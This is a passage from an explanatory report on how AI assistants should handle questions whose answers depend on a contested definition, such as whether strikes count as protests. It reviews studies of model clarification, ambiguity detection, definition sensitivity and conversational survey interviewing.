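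Other recent studies found higher rates of asking, on different tasks. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts from which the researchers had removed the thing the question was about. A missing subject is much more obvious than an unstated definition. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of long agent sessions, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models don't always ask more. When models followed written instructions to place pieces in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and the later GPT-5.5 in only 8.8%. Because the tasks differ so much, we can't infer from these rates how the newer models would do on Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions.

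### Comparing several answers to the same question

A system can have a model answer the question ten times and treat variation as a sign of ambiguity. But answers can vary even when a question isn't ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, give the example "Where is the Colosseum?" A model might answer Rome, Italy or Europe, and all three are true together. The method can also miss a real ambiguity. A model that always counts strikes as protests will report 113 protests every time, because it keeps making the same unstated choice.

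Lee and colleagues propose a better criterion. A question is ambiguous if it has two valid answers that can't both be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta that of the US state. The criterion also works for contested categories, since no single definition makes both 113 and 101 the correct number of protests. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are unambiguous.

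One detector generates up to ten candidate answers and has a second model judge whether each pair is contradictory. A small classifier then uses the pattern of contradictions to decide whether the question is ambiguous. On factual questions, with Qwen2.5-14B generating the answers, the detector had an F1 score of 61.3 out of 100, and the next best method had 50.9. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the ambiguous questions and rarely flags others by mistake. Simply counting the different answers never correctly recognised an unambiguous question, because it counted paraphrases as different answers. The detector can only compare the candidates it is given, so it can't find a conflict between 113 and 101 if the model never produces 101.

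Baan and colleagues showed a model ten of its earlier answers to a question and had it decide whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. It was supposed to ask if the answers reflected different readings of the question, and decline if they were inconsistent guesses at one fact. With one version of the instructions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the questions it didn't decline rose from 40.1% to 63.8%, largely because it declined questions it would have got wrong. All six models improved, but they still had trouble telling whether a question was ambiguous or they just didn't know the answer.

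### Counting only the readings a model can answer

Tang and colleagues argue that a system should consider what information the particular model has. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the full set of correct answers the question's *world ambiguity*. A model that has information about only the 2016 film can give only one of these answers, so the question has no *model ambiguity* for that model.

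To find the readings a model can answer, they first define a valid clarification as a more specific version of the question that has exactly one correct answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer. If every correct answer has at least one valid clarification, each correct answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent clarifications.

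This way of counting fits the flat-answer rule. All four definitions of "protest" give the same answer to "Were there more than 50?", so they form one group and the assistant has nothing to clarify. They form two groups for "Were there more than 100?" and four for "How many were there?"

Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, goes from an answer to a clarification and back again:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, then combine the lists and merge answers that mean the same thing.
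2. For each answer, ask the model to rewrite the question so that this answer is the only correct one.
3. Ask the model each rewritten question ten times. Keep the original answer if it is the most common response and comes back at least six times.

The CircleClar experiments used four models and three datasets: AmbigQA, a hand-checked set of 100 questions drawn mostly from AmbigQA, and a set of ambiguous database requests. CircleClar had the best F1 for recovering the answers a model could give in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the hand-checked questions with GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 74.1, while the best alternative scored 63.9. But with GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it scored 68.9 and the alternative scored 77.9. Asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers scored 68.5, almost as much as CircleClar's full cycle. The cycle helps mostly by discarding wrong answers,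 and stronger models propose fewer of them.

Tang and colleagues then have the model decline if no answers survive, answer if one does, and ask the user if several do. This makes sense as an account of which answers the model can act on, but a model that has information about only the 2016 film and answers without qualification will mislead a user who means the 1967 one. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the method also leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. An assistant could at least mention those.

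Contested categories create a further problem, because the cycle starts from an answer and looks for a question that fits it. If the model lists 4 as a possible number of protests, it could rewrite the question to use definition E, the self-serving one from the mayor's office. It would then get 4 every time, and the answer would pass the test. It is safer to start with defensible definitions and see which answers follow from them.

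### Swapping one definition for another

Mamaev and colleagues collected 25 definitions from datasets and studies, five of protest and four each of assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under each definition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model could label a text "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate".

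A model's label might also change just because the prompt is worded differently. As a control, Mamaev and colleagues rewrote seven of the definitions twice each without changing their rules, which brought the number of prompts to 39.

For two definitions *d* and *d′*, the disagreement rate is the share of texts that a model labels differently:

δ(*d*, *d′*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*(*u*, *d*) ≠ *y*(*u*, *d′*)]

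Here *n* is the number of texts labelled under both definitions, *y*(*u*, *d*) is the label of text *u* under definition *d*, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. *Definition sensitivity* is the average of this rate over all pairs of competing definitions. The *paraphrase floor* is the average of this rate over pairs of wordings of one definition.

For example, the event log lists 113 events in year 2. Definitions A and B differ only on the 12 strikes, so their disagreement rate is 12/113, or about 11%. A and C differ on both the strikes and the 26 small gatherings, so their rate is 38/113, or about 34%. The average over all six pairs of definitions is about 22%.

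The next table gives Mamaev and colleagues' results, with definition sensitivity before the slash and the paraphrase floor after it, both as percentages.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
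| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, and rewording a definition changed 1.4% to 22.2%. Swapping had the larger effect for every concept and every model, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. This is good evidence that the models responded to the rules in the definitions as well as to the wording.

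Two texts show why the labels changed. One describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that requires three participants and rejected it under one that requires 50. The other describes nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted it under the 2021 rules of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, and rejected it under the 2024 rules, which exclude strikes. In both cases, the models' explanations named the clause that changed the label.

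The definition also greatly affected the totals. Across the five definitions of protest, the share of the 3,249 protest texts that a model counted ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%. The order of the definitions from strictest to broadest was the same for all three models.

The percentages don't show which concepts are most contested, because they also depend on the texts. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases of protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism. They chose the hate speech texts at random, and no model labeled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. With so few plausible examples, changing the definition could change only a few labels.

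Some of the changes are also noise. When Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 identical prompts about assassination a second time, 12.2% of its labels changed, about the same as when they reworded the definition. The models also made logical mistakes. Two definitions of assassination differed only in whether the victim had to die, so every text that met the stricter definition should also have met the looser one. Depending on the model, between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts labeled as meeting the stricter definition were labeled as not meeting the looser one.

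Changes from "include" to "indeterminate" and from "include" to "exclude" both count as disagreements, but an assistant should treat them differently. If a definition requires 50 people and the report doesn't give the size of the crowd, the assistant needs that number, and the "indeterminate" label at least shows that it is missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when a model has to give a borderline case a definite label, the result can look as though it followed directly from the rules.

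### Why the 61% figure for fake news is misleading

Claude Sonnet 5's definition sensitivity for fake news, 61.0%, is the highest in the study, but it doesn't show that the definitions sharply divided the texts into fake news and other claims. Sonnet hardly ever called anything fake news and mostly answered "exclude" or "indeterminate". The texts were single-sentence claims, and some of the definitions required facts about the news outlet, which the texts didn't contain.

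Mamaev and colleagues sent the model the 600 texts in 12 batches, and it also gave nearly every text in a batch the same label. Under one definition, it labelled almost everything "exclude", and under two others, almost everything "indeterminate". Under the fourth, it labelled four batches "indeterminate" and eight "exclude".

This pattern is enough to produce the figure. Of the six pairs of definitions, two differ on all 12 batches, two on eight, one on four and one on none, for an average of about 61%. The 22.2% paraphrase floor has a similar explanation. Both rewordings of the fourth definition led Sonnet to exclude everything, so each differs from the original on four of the 12 batches, but not from the other rewording. When Mamaev and colleagues reran one of those four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude".

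As Mamaev and colleagues point out, the study therefore has about 12 independent observations of how Sonnet labels fake news, rather than 600. Gemma and Qwen also rarely labeled these texts "include" (their sensitivities were 17.2% and 14.3%), so their figures show little about how the definitions would affect the labeling of real examples of fake news.

### A test for a single question

Mamaev and colleagues designed their comparison for large sets of texts, but an assistant could adapt it to one question:

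1. Find the category word that the answer might depend on, and list two to four definitions that are each supported by the law, experts, common use or the user's purpose. If the user's document defines the word, include that definition.
2. Answer the question under each definition in a separate run, and change nothing else in the prompt. Allow "the record doesn't say" as an answer.
3. Reword one definition twice without changing its rule and answer again. Also repeat one of the original prompts exactly.
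4. Compare the answers.

| Result | What the assistant should conclude |
|---|---|
| Every run gives the same answer | The choice among these definitions doesn't matter, so it can answer directly |
| The answer changes with the definition but not with the wording | The answer depends on the definition, and the assistant should find the clause responsible |
| The answer changes when the definition is only reworded | A case may be borderline, or the model may be inconsistent |
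| The answer changes when the prompt is identical | The model is inconsistent, so its other changes prove little |
| One definition gives "the record doesn't say" | A fact is missing, and the assistant should find it or say what it is |

The assistant has to compare answers to the user's question, not labels for individual events. On average, two definitions label 22% of the events in year 2 differently, but under all four there were more than 50 protests. Conversely, if a rewording of definition B leads the model to drop one doubtful gathering, that is enough to change the answer to "Were there more than 100?" In that case the assistant should look at the gathering, because the dispute about strikes didn't change the answer.

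A sensitivity percentage isn't very informative for a single question. Protests increased under every definition except D, yet three of the six pairs of definitions give different answers, so the sensitivity is 50%. The flat-answer rule requires a qualification if even one defensible definition changes the answer.

The test takes seven runs for four definitions, two rewordings and one repeat, which would be too many for most questions. A count takes less work to check, because the assistant can sort the events by kind once and then add up the kinds that each definition includes. For other questions, it could start with the two definitions that seem furthest apart and stop if they give different answers. If the answers match, it should still try the other definitions. In the event log, A and C seem furthest apart but both give an increase, so an assistant that compared only those two would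 miss the decrease under D.

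## Asking the user what they mean

When an assistant notices that its answer depends on whether strikes count as protests, the obvious thing to do is ask the user. Survey researchers have long studied a similar problem, because respondents often don't know what definitions a survey uses. Suppose a US government survey asks whether a household has bought furniture in the past year, and the household has bought a floor lamp. The respondent knows about the lamp but can't answer correctly without knowing whether it counts as furniture, which in this survey it doesn't. An assistant asked about "protests" is in the same position, even if it has a complete event log.

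Some survey organisations use strictly standardised interviewing, which forbids interviewers to explain questions. The interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you". This is meant to give everyone the same words and keep interviewers from influencing the answers. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer also reads the question as written, but can then explain it in their own words, even if the respondent has not asked.

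### Lamps, babysitters and a sister at college

*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared the two methods in a laboratory. Professional interviewers telephoned respondents and asked them questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The respondents answered about invented people, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers couldn't see. This let Schober and Conrad mark every answer right or wrong by the official definitions.

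Half the cases were clear and half were difficult. For example, one question was whether Pat had more than one job last week. The answer is clearly no if she babysat for one family all week, but if she babysat for several, it depends on what counts as a job. The official definition counts babysitting for several families as one job, because babysitters often have several employers.

*Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* (Conrad and Schober, 1999) reports that in clear cases, nearly all answers were correct in both standardised and conversational interviews. In difficult cases, respondents got 28% right in standardised interviews and 87% right in conversational ones. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

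Schober and Conrad then worked with Scott Fricker to test three partial forms of clarification with 55 interviewers and 109 respondents. They first presented the comparison in 1999, and *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) gives the full account.

| When the interviewer could explain a word | How | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
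| Never | | 3.4 minutes |
| Only on request | Reading from the official definition | 7.8 minutes |
| Only on request | In their own words | 7.4 minutes |
| On request or unasked | Reading from the official definition | 7.6 minutes |
| On request or unasked | In their own words | 11.5 minutes |

On difficult cases, the three partial forms gave accuracy between 28% and 87%. Respondents did better when interviewers could also explain a word without being asked. Letting interviewers use their own words seemed to help mainly when they could also do this. Across the five techniques, each additional minute was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 7 percentage points. Some of that time was unnecessary, since people in the fully conversational interviews also used more than four times as many words on the clear cases as people in the standardised ones.

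The experimenters deliberately made half the cases difficult, so these results don't show how often real respondents need help. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, interviewed 227 people across the United States about their own homes and purchases. Everyone had a standardised interview first. About a week later a different interviewer asked the same ten questions, using the standardised method with 118 people and the conversational one with 109.

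Conrad and Schober couldn't check what people had bought, so they relied on two indirect measures. The first was how often respondents changed their answers in the second interview. They changed 21.8% of them when that interview was conversational and 11.0% when it was standardised. Changed answers aren't necessarily better, but the second measure was whether purchases fitted the official definitions, since respondents who said they had bought something also had to list it. Only 57% of the purchases listed in the first interview fitted. In the second, 57% fitted when the interview was standardised and 95% when it was conversational.

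One respondent said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college. The interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she repeated "five". In the second interview she said five again, but changed her answer to four when the interviewer explained that people living away at school don't count.

This time the conversational interviews took a median of 9 minutes, compared with 5 for the standardised ones. In a sample of transcripts, interviewers explained something on 143 questions, but respondents kept their original answer on 108 of them.

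### Why people answer without asking

Letting people ask when they are unsure may not be enough, because they often don't ask. In the laboratory, respondents who could get an explanation asked for one in only 47% of the difficult cases, even though the experimenters had warned them that the survey might use ordinary words in unusual ways. They had some sense of when they needed help, since they asked in only 15.8% of the clear cases. In the household interviews, respondents asked on just 4% of the questions.

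In *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, Conrad and Schober think the main reason people don't ask what a question means is that it seems clear to them, because they don't notice that their concept differs from the questioner's. In interviews about smoking, respondents almost never asked what "smoking" or "cigarettes" meant, but a questionnaire afterwards indicated that they had misunderstood the survey's key concepts 49% of the time.

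Other respondents may notice a problem but prefer not to mention it, because admitting confusion about an everyday word can be embarrassing and explaining the confusion takes effort. Conrad and Schober tried to remove both obstacles with a computer survey in which people could click on a word to see its definition. People who were simply free to look up definitions did so about 23% of the time. Another group was told that they would probably answer wrongly without the definitions, and they looked them up about 81% of the time. The warning raised accuracy on difficult cases from 49.4% to 78.8%. But both groups clicked about as often in clear cases as in difficult ones, so the warning didn't make people any better at noticing which words they had misunderstood.

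Conrad and Schober also had the computer offer a definition if the respondent did nothing for a while. Among people who hadn't received the warning, accuracy on difficult cases was 55.0% with this feature and 49.4% without it. Most of them had answered before the computer offered help. Hesitation is a poor way to detect misunderstanding when people are confident in a wrong interpretation.

The interviewers in the household study didn't wait for such signs. They gave 96% of their explanations without being asked, and on 44% of the questions they explained a word right after reading the question. They could do this because they knew the definitions and had a good idea of which parts people get wrong.

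The user and the assistant can both fail to notice that an answer depends on a definition. A user who has always thought of strikes as protests won't think to say so, and a model that makes the same assumption every time won't hesitate either. Trying another definition to see whether the answer changes is a safer check, because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling unsure.

### Later survey studies

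In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020), interviewers repeated ten questions to 490 people at the end of a regular US consumer survey. Respondents changed 18.3% of their answers when the repeat was conversational and 13.1% when it was standardised. The gap is smaller than in 2000, but it appeared for questions about opinions as well as facts. Hubbard and colleagues didn't check the answers against an independent record, so they had to infer from the earlier experiments that the additional changes were improvements.

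Respondents changed their answers after 35% of the explanations that interviewers gave following a sign of confusion, such as a pause or an "um", compared with 24% of those given before the respondent could speak. This comparison covers only interviewers who had scored low on a test of judging situations from tone of voice, because the high scorers almost never explained a word in advance. The high scorers' conversational interviews were half a minute shorter, and respondents changed just as many answers in them.

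Critics of conversational interviewing worry that letting interviewers say what they like will make the answers depend on who is asking. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey. The method improved the answers without substantially increasing how much they varied from one interviewer to another.

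Explanations don't always clear up misunderstandings, however. Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) returned to tobacco use in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, which draws on 131 interviews. People interpreted even "smoking" and "every day" in surprisingly different ways, and discussing the definitions with the interviewer sometimes didn't help.

People also often skip written definitions. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, gave 1,014 people an online survey with questions such as how many hours of television they had watched in the past week. The definition of watching television excluded streaming. Respondents stayed on the page long enough to read the definition 29% of the time when it was a dense paragraph, and 65% of the time when it was in bullet points alone. The most effective format was a short spoken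 explanation alongside bullet points, which moved answers towards the definitions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

### When the questioner has no definition to reveal

In all these experiments, somebody had written the definition before the interview began. An interviewer who explains that lamps don't count is reporting a decision already made, and the 87% in the first experiment is the share of answers that agreed with such decisions. A user who has never thought about strikes hasn't decided what counts as one.

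Survey definitions can also be stranger than what a user is likely to mean. In the housing survey, a room its owner designed as a study doesn't count as a bedroom, even if someone sleeps in it every night. Few respondents would guess such a rule, though Conrad and Schober point out that survey designers may have good reasons for it. When a user means a word in its everyday sense, an assistant's first guess may be right more often than the respondents' guesses were.

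The experiments therefore most strongly support asking when the user already has a definition, as the labour historian does, or is working with a document that contains one. Other users may find it easier to say why they need the answer, and the assistant can then apply the purpose rule.

### Training a model to ask

In *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a user looking at a financial table asks, "What is the recorded investment for Americas?" The table has one figure for leases, 3,419, and another for loans, 6,726. The user might want either figure, both, or an average. Chen and colleagues want the model to ask which kind of investment the user means. They consider it an incorrect assumption to give only the lease figure, and overhedging to give both.

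Their training method, *Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training* (ACT), is based on pairs of better and worse responses:

1. Take a conversation in which the right action at some point, either asking or answering, is already known. The original reply is the winning response. Have a large model write a reply that takes the other action, and make that the losing response.
2. Have the model in training write its own reply. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its reply becomes the new losing response.
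3. If it rightly asks a question, have another model play the user and reply. Continue until the model in training gives an answer.
4. Compare that answer with the correct one. If it is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the winning response. If not, the whole exchange becomes the losing response, even though asking was the right decision.
5. Adjust the model to make the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely, and repeat.

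The last step uses an existing method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ( β log [π(*w*|*p*) / π₀(*w*|*p*)] − β log [π(*l*|*p*) / π₀(*l*|*p*)] )

*p* is the conversation so far, and *w* and *l* are the winning and losing responses. π is the probability the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much these changes in probability count. The quantity falls as the winning response gains probability relative to the losing one.

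Chen and colleagues mainly trained Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model. The next table shows results on questions about financial tables after training on only 50 conversations. The first column of scores measures how well the model chose between asking and answering. The second measures how closely its final answers matched the correct ones after it asked a question.

| Training method | Choice to ask or answer (F1) | Answers after asking (F1) |
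|---|---|---|
| Imitating the original replies | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

The simulated conversations hardly affected whether the model asked a question, but they made the model considerably better at using the reply. A model that learns only when to ask can ask a sensible question and then ignore or misread the reply.

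ACT's advantage over plain imitation shrank with more data. After 250 conversations, ACT scored 89.6 on choosing whether to ask, and imitation scored 86.9. On a reading-comprehension task, imitation was slightly better at this choice after 100 and 250 conversations, though ACT still gave better final answers.

On requests for database queries, the ACT model, after training on 250 conversations, chose correctly between asking and answering 99.9% of the time, but only 52.3% of its final queries returned the right result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten example conversations in its prompt and no special training, chose correctly 72.1% of the time and got 63.5% of the queries right. Both models are old now, but the comparison shows that a model can be excellent at deciding when to ask and still mediocre at writing the queries.

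ACT also requires the correct final answer to each training conversation. Like the self-play training of Berant and colleagues, it therefore suits questions whose askers had one reading in mind from the start.

### Scoring a whole conversation

A model can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a test that accounts for how many questions a model asks and whether they help. The model receives an ambiguous question and can ask up to five clarifying questions before it answers. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, plays a user who has one meaning in mind.

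The score for a conversation, called the reward, is

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model identifies the intended reading and 0 if it doesn't. The model incurs penalties for the amount of text it produces, for questions that don't help separate the possible readings, for asking again after the user's meaning is clear, and for failing to commit to an answer.

*Regret* is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference strategy that works directly with the list of possible readings. Ta and colleagues also normalise regret by dividing it by the amount the reference strategy gains over answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the reference strategy, and 1 means it did no better than the best immediate guess.

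| Model | Found the intended reading | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

These results are for factual questions and a cooperative user. Llama 4 Scout found the intended reading as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, which cancelled most of the benefit of asking. K2-V2 rarely asked questions and found the intended reading only 39.1% of the time.

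K2-Think V2's score makes its questioning look worse than it was. It asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout, but its cost was 21 times as high, so most of the loss must come from the length of its output. A user who never sees the model's reasoning might mind that length much less than the score suggests.

In a separate test on product recommendations, Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models, with a normalised regret of 0.99. After Ta and colleagues subtracted a penalty for asking questions, it did barely better than if it had guessed immediately.

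When users gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, but its success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1%. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions and was no more successful. The program had still chosen a definite meaning for each of these users, so the results don't cover users who have none in mind.

Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity is apparent from the wording, and they acknowledge that this may leave out subtler cases. A question like "Did protests increase?" might have been excluded.

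### How people react to additional questions

Simulated users never get annoyed, but the survey studies give some idea of how real people react to a discussion of what words mean. Their respondents, though, were helping researchers rather than waiting for answers to their own questions.

Conversational interviewing didn't clearly drive people away. In the household study, 82.9% of the people approached for a conversational second interview completed it, compared with 89.7% for the standardised one, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. But everyone had already agreed to two interviews and finished the first, so less patient people had probably dropped out. In Spiegelman and Conrad's online survey, where people could skip the spoken definitions and often did, 61% of those who rated the effort of playing them called it "not at all burdensome", and only 7% called it very or extremely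 burdensome.

People seem less tolerant of clarification they don't need. Conrad and Schober mention preliminary evidence that respondents dislike getting the full definition with every question. Asking whether strikes count as protests before answering "Were there more than 50 protests?" would waste the user's time in a similar way.

### What makes a clarifying question useful

Two exchanges in Schober and colleagues' published transcripts show the difference between a specific question and a general one. In both, the interviewer asks whether Kelly bought household furniture. One respondent asks whether a lamp counts, hears that it doesn't, and answers no. The other asks, "What do you mean by household furniture?" The interviewer reads out a list of what counts, from tables and footstools to room dividers and unfinished furniture, and then the exclusions. The respondent has to ask for the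 question again. The second exchange was longer partly because the interviewer had to read from a script, but the first respondent had also made the interviewer's job easy by naming the one item in doubt.

Accurate information helps little if it doesn't address what the person is unsure about. In 46 difficult cases, interviewers read or paraphrased correct parts of a definition that were irrelevant to the respondent's situation. Respondents got only 33% of those cases right, hardly better than with no explanation.

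For the event log, "What do you mean by protest?" has the same weakness. The user might reasonably reply "people demonstrating in public about something", which doesn't settle whether to include a picket line, so the assistant would have to ask again. The assistant could instead ask "Should strikes count?", since the log records strikes separately and the user can answer in one word.

A clarifying question has to be specific, and the user's reply also has to affect the answer. If definitions A to D are the only candidates, strikes affect the answers to only some questions about the log.

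| The user's question | After "Should strikes count?" | After "Should small gatherings count?" |
|---|---|---|
| Did protests increase? | "No" settles it; "yes" leaves it open | "Yes" settles it; "no" leaves it open |
| More than 100 in year 2? | Still open after either reply | Settled by either reply |
| How many in year 2? | Two figures remain | Two figures remain |
| More than 50 in year 2? | No need to ask | No need to ask |

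Whether there were more than 100 protests depends only on whether small gatherings count. The total is 113 or 101 with them and 87 or 75 without them, depending on whether strikes count. Asking the user about strikes would therefore try their patience without changing the answer. The assistant should work out what it would say after each possible reply before it asks a question.

If the user wants the exact number, the assistant needs to know which kinds of event to count. It can ask, "Which should I count: large marches, small gatherings, strikes?" Asking about them together takes one turn instead of two, and the user doesn't have to come up with a definition.

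The general question's one advantage is that it can reveal a definition the assistant hasn't considered. A user might reply that a protest is anything the police had to attend. When the assistant doubts that its list of definitions is complete, it can add "or something else?" to the specific question, or ask what the figure is for.

The assistant should ask without suggesting an answer. Schober and colleagues describe an interviewer who asked whether anyone in a household had a business. The respondent mentioned Harry, who had done some gardening on the side since he retired. After several follow-up questions, the interviewer suggested that this was "technically" not really a business, and the respondent agreed. Asking "You don't want strikes in there, do you?" would lead the user in a similar way. It also helps to ask before giving any totals. A mayor who already knows that leaving out strikes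 and small gatherings lowers the count from 113 to 75 may choose the definition that gives the preferred number.

Finally, the assistant should accept "I don't know" or "whatever is normal" as a reply. Either one means the user has no firm definition in mind, so asking again is unlikely to help. The assistant can then choose a sensible definition and say which one it used.

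## Answering under a stated definition

A user who replies "whatever is normal" leaves the choice of definition to the assistant, which can then pick one and state it in the answer. Suppose a journalist who has been asking about street demonstrations wants to know how many protests there were in year 2. A good answer would be "Leaving out strikes, there were 101 protests: 75 large marches and 26 small gatherings. Adding the 12 strikes would make it 113."

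An assistant can write an answer like this in four steps:

1. *Choose a definition* that has support in law, expert use, common use or the user's purpose. The journalist cares about demonstrations, which is a reason to use definition B.
2. *Name it in a few words.* "Leaving out strikes" is enough.
3. *Answer under that definition.*
4. *Say what would change under the main alternative.*

The main alternative is the definition this user is most likely to prefer among those that would change the answer, so it can differ from one question to the next. If the journalist asks whether protests increased, the answer is still yes with strikes included, because the total under definition A rises from 110 to 113. The answer is no only under definition D, so the assistant should mention that one: "Leaving out strikes, protests rose from 80 to 101. They fell slightly if you count strikes but not small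 gatherings."

When the user wants a count, the assistant can cover the other definitions by listing the count's parts. A user who has the figures 75, 26 and 12 can work out the total under all four definitions. A yes-or-no answer can't be broken down this way, so the assistant has to state the rival definition and the answer it gives. It could say that the finance minister's assassination was terrorism if any violence meant to change government policy counts, but apparently not if the killer must also have meant to frighten the public.

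### Wordings that hide the definition

An answer can mention definitions without telling the user what the assistant counted.

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| "There were 101 protests." | This is a silent guess, and the user can't tell that it leaves out strikes |
| "There were 101 protests, though definitions vary." | The user still doesn't know which definition the assistant used |
| "By the standard definition, there were 101 protests." | It doesn't say what the definition is, and researchers use several |
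| "There were 101 protests, meaning public gatherings that press a demand." | A picket line fits this description, so it doesn't explain why strikes are missing |
| "There were 101 protests, since strikes aren't protests." | It presents one side of a dispute as a fact |

The fourth answer is the easiest to write by accident because it looks like a careful dictionary definition. It has the same fault as the survey interviewers' explanations that were accurate but irrelevant to the respondent's situation. The few words in step 2 should name the part of the definition that affects the answer.

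The definition should also be in the same sentence as the number. A user who copies "Leaving out strikes, 101" into an article will probably keep the condition, but could easily miss a note three paragraphs later. If the user wants only a chart, the assistant can put the definition in the title, as in "Protests per year, excluding strikes".

### How a stated definition lets the user correct the answer

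If the labour historian gets the answer meant for the journalist, the historian can reply "include strikes" and get 113. If the assistant says only "There were 101 protests", the historian has no reason to object, because 101 is plausible. Accommodation, in Lewis's sense, also requires a recognisable standard, because people can accept or reject a standard only if they can tell what it is.

This works only if the figure follows the definition that the answer names. If the assistant says "leaving out strikes" but has counted two of them by mistake, it will report 103, and a user who adds the 12 strikes will get 115 instead of 113. Models don't always apply definitions consistently. Mamaev and colleagues found that models judged some texts to meet a strict definition of assassination but not a looser one.

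Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested how well three models follow a definition in the prompt. They used 1,244 human-written questions, each of which gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the new meaning from the prompt, both GPT models used the ordinary one about 98% of the time.

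### When a document defines its own words

Contracts, technical manuals and online communities often give familiar words special meanings. In one distribution agreement that Wu and Xiao discuss, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The reporting clause contains no sign of the narrow meaning, because the drafter expected readers to know the definitions already.

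The multiple-choice questions had four options each and came from four kinds of source: an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, real commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. Each model answered with and without the definition, which was the contract's own wording for the contracts and, for the other sources in this table, a short explanation a model wrote from the source.

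| Source of the questions | Model | Correct without definition | Correct with definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabulary | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.5% | 97.1% |
| Invented vocabulary | GPT-6-astra | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Contracts | GPT-5.6-terra | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Reddit glossaries | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.9% | 81.5% |
| Reddit glossaries | GPT-6-astra | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Exchange documentation | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.8% | 80.7% |
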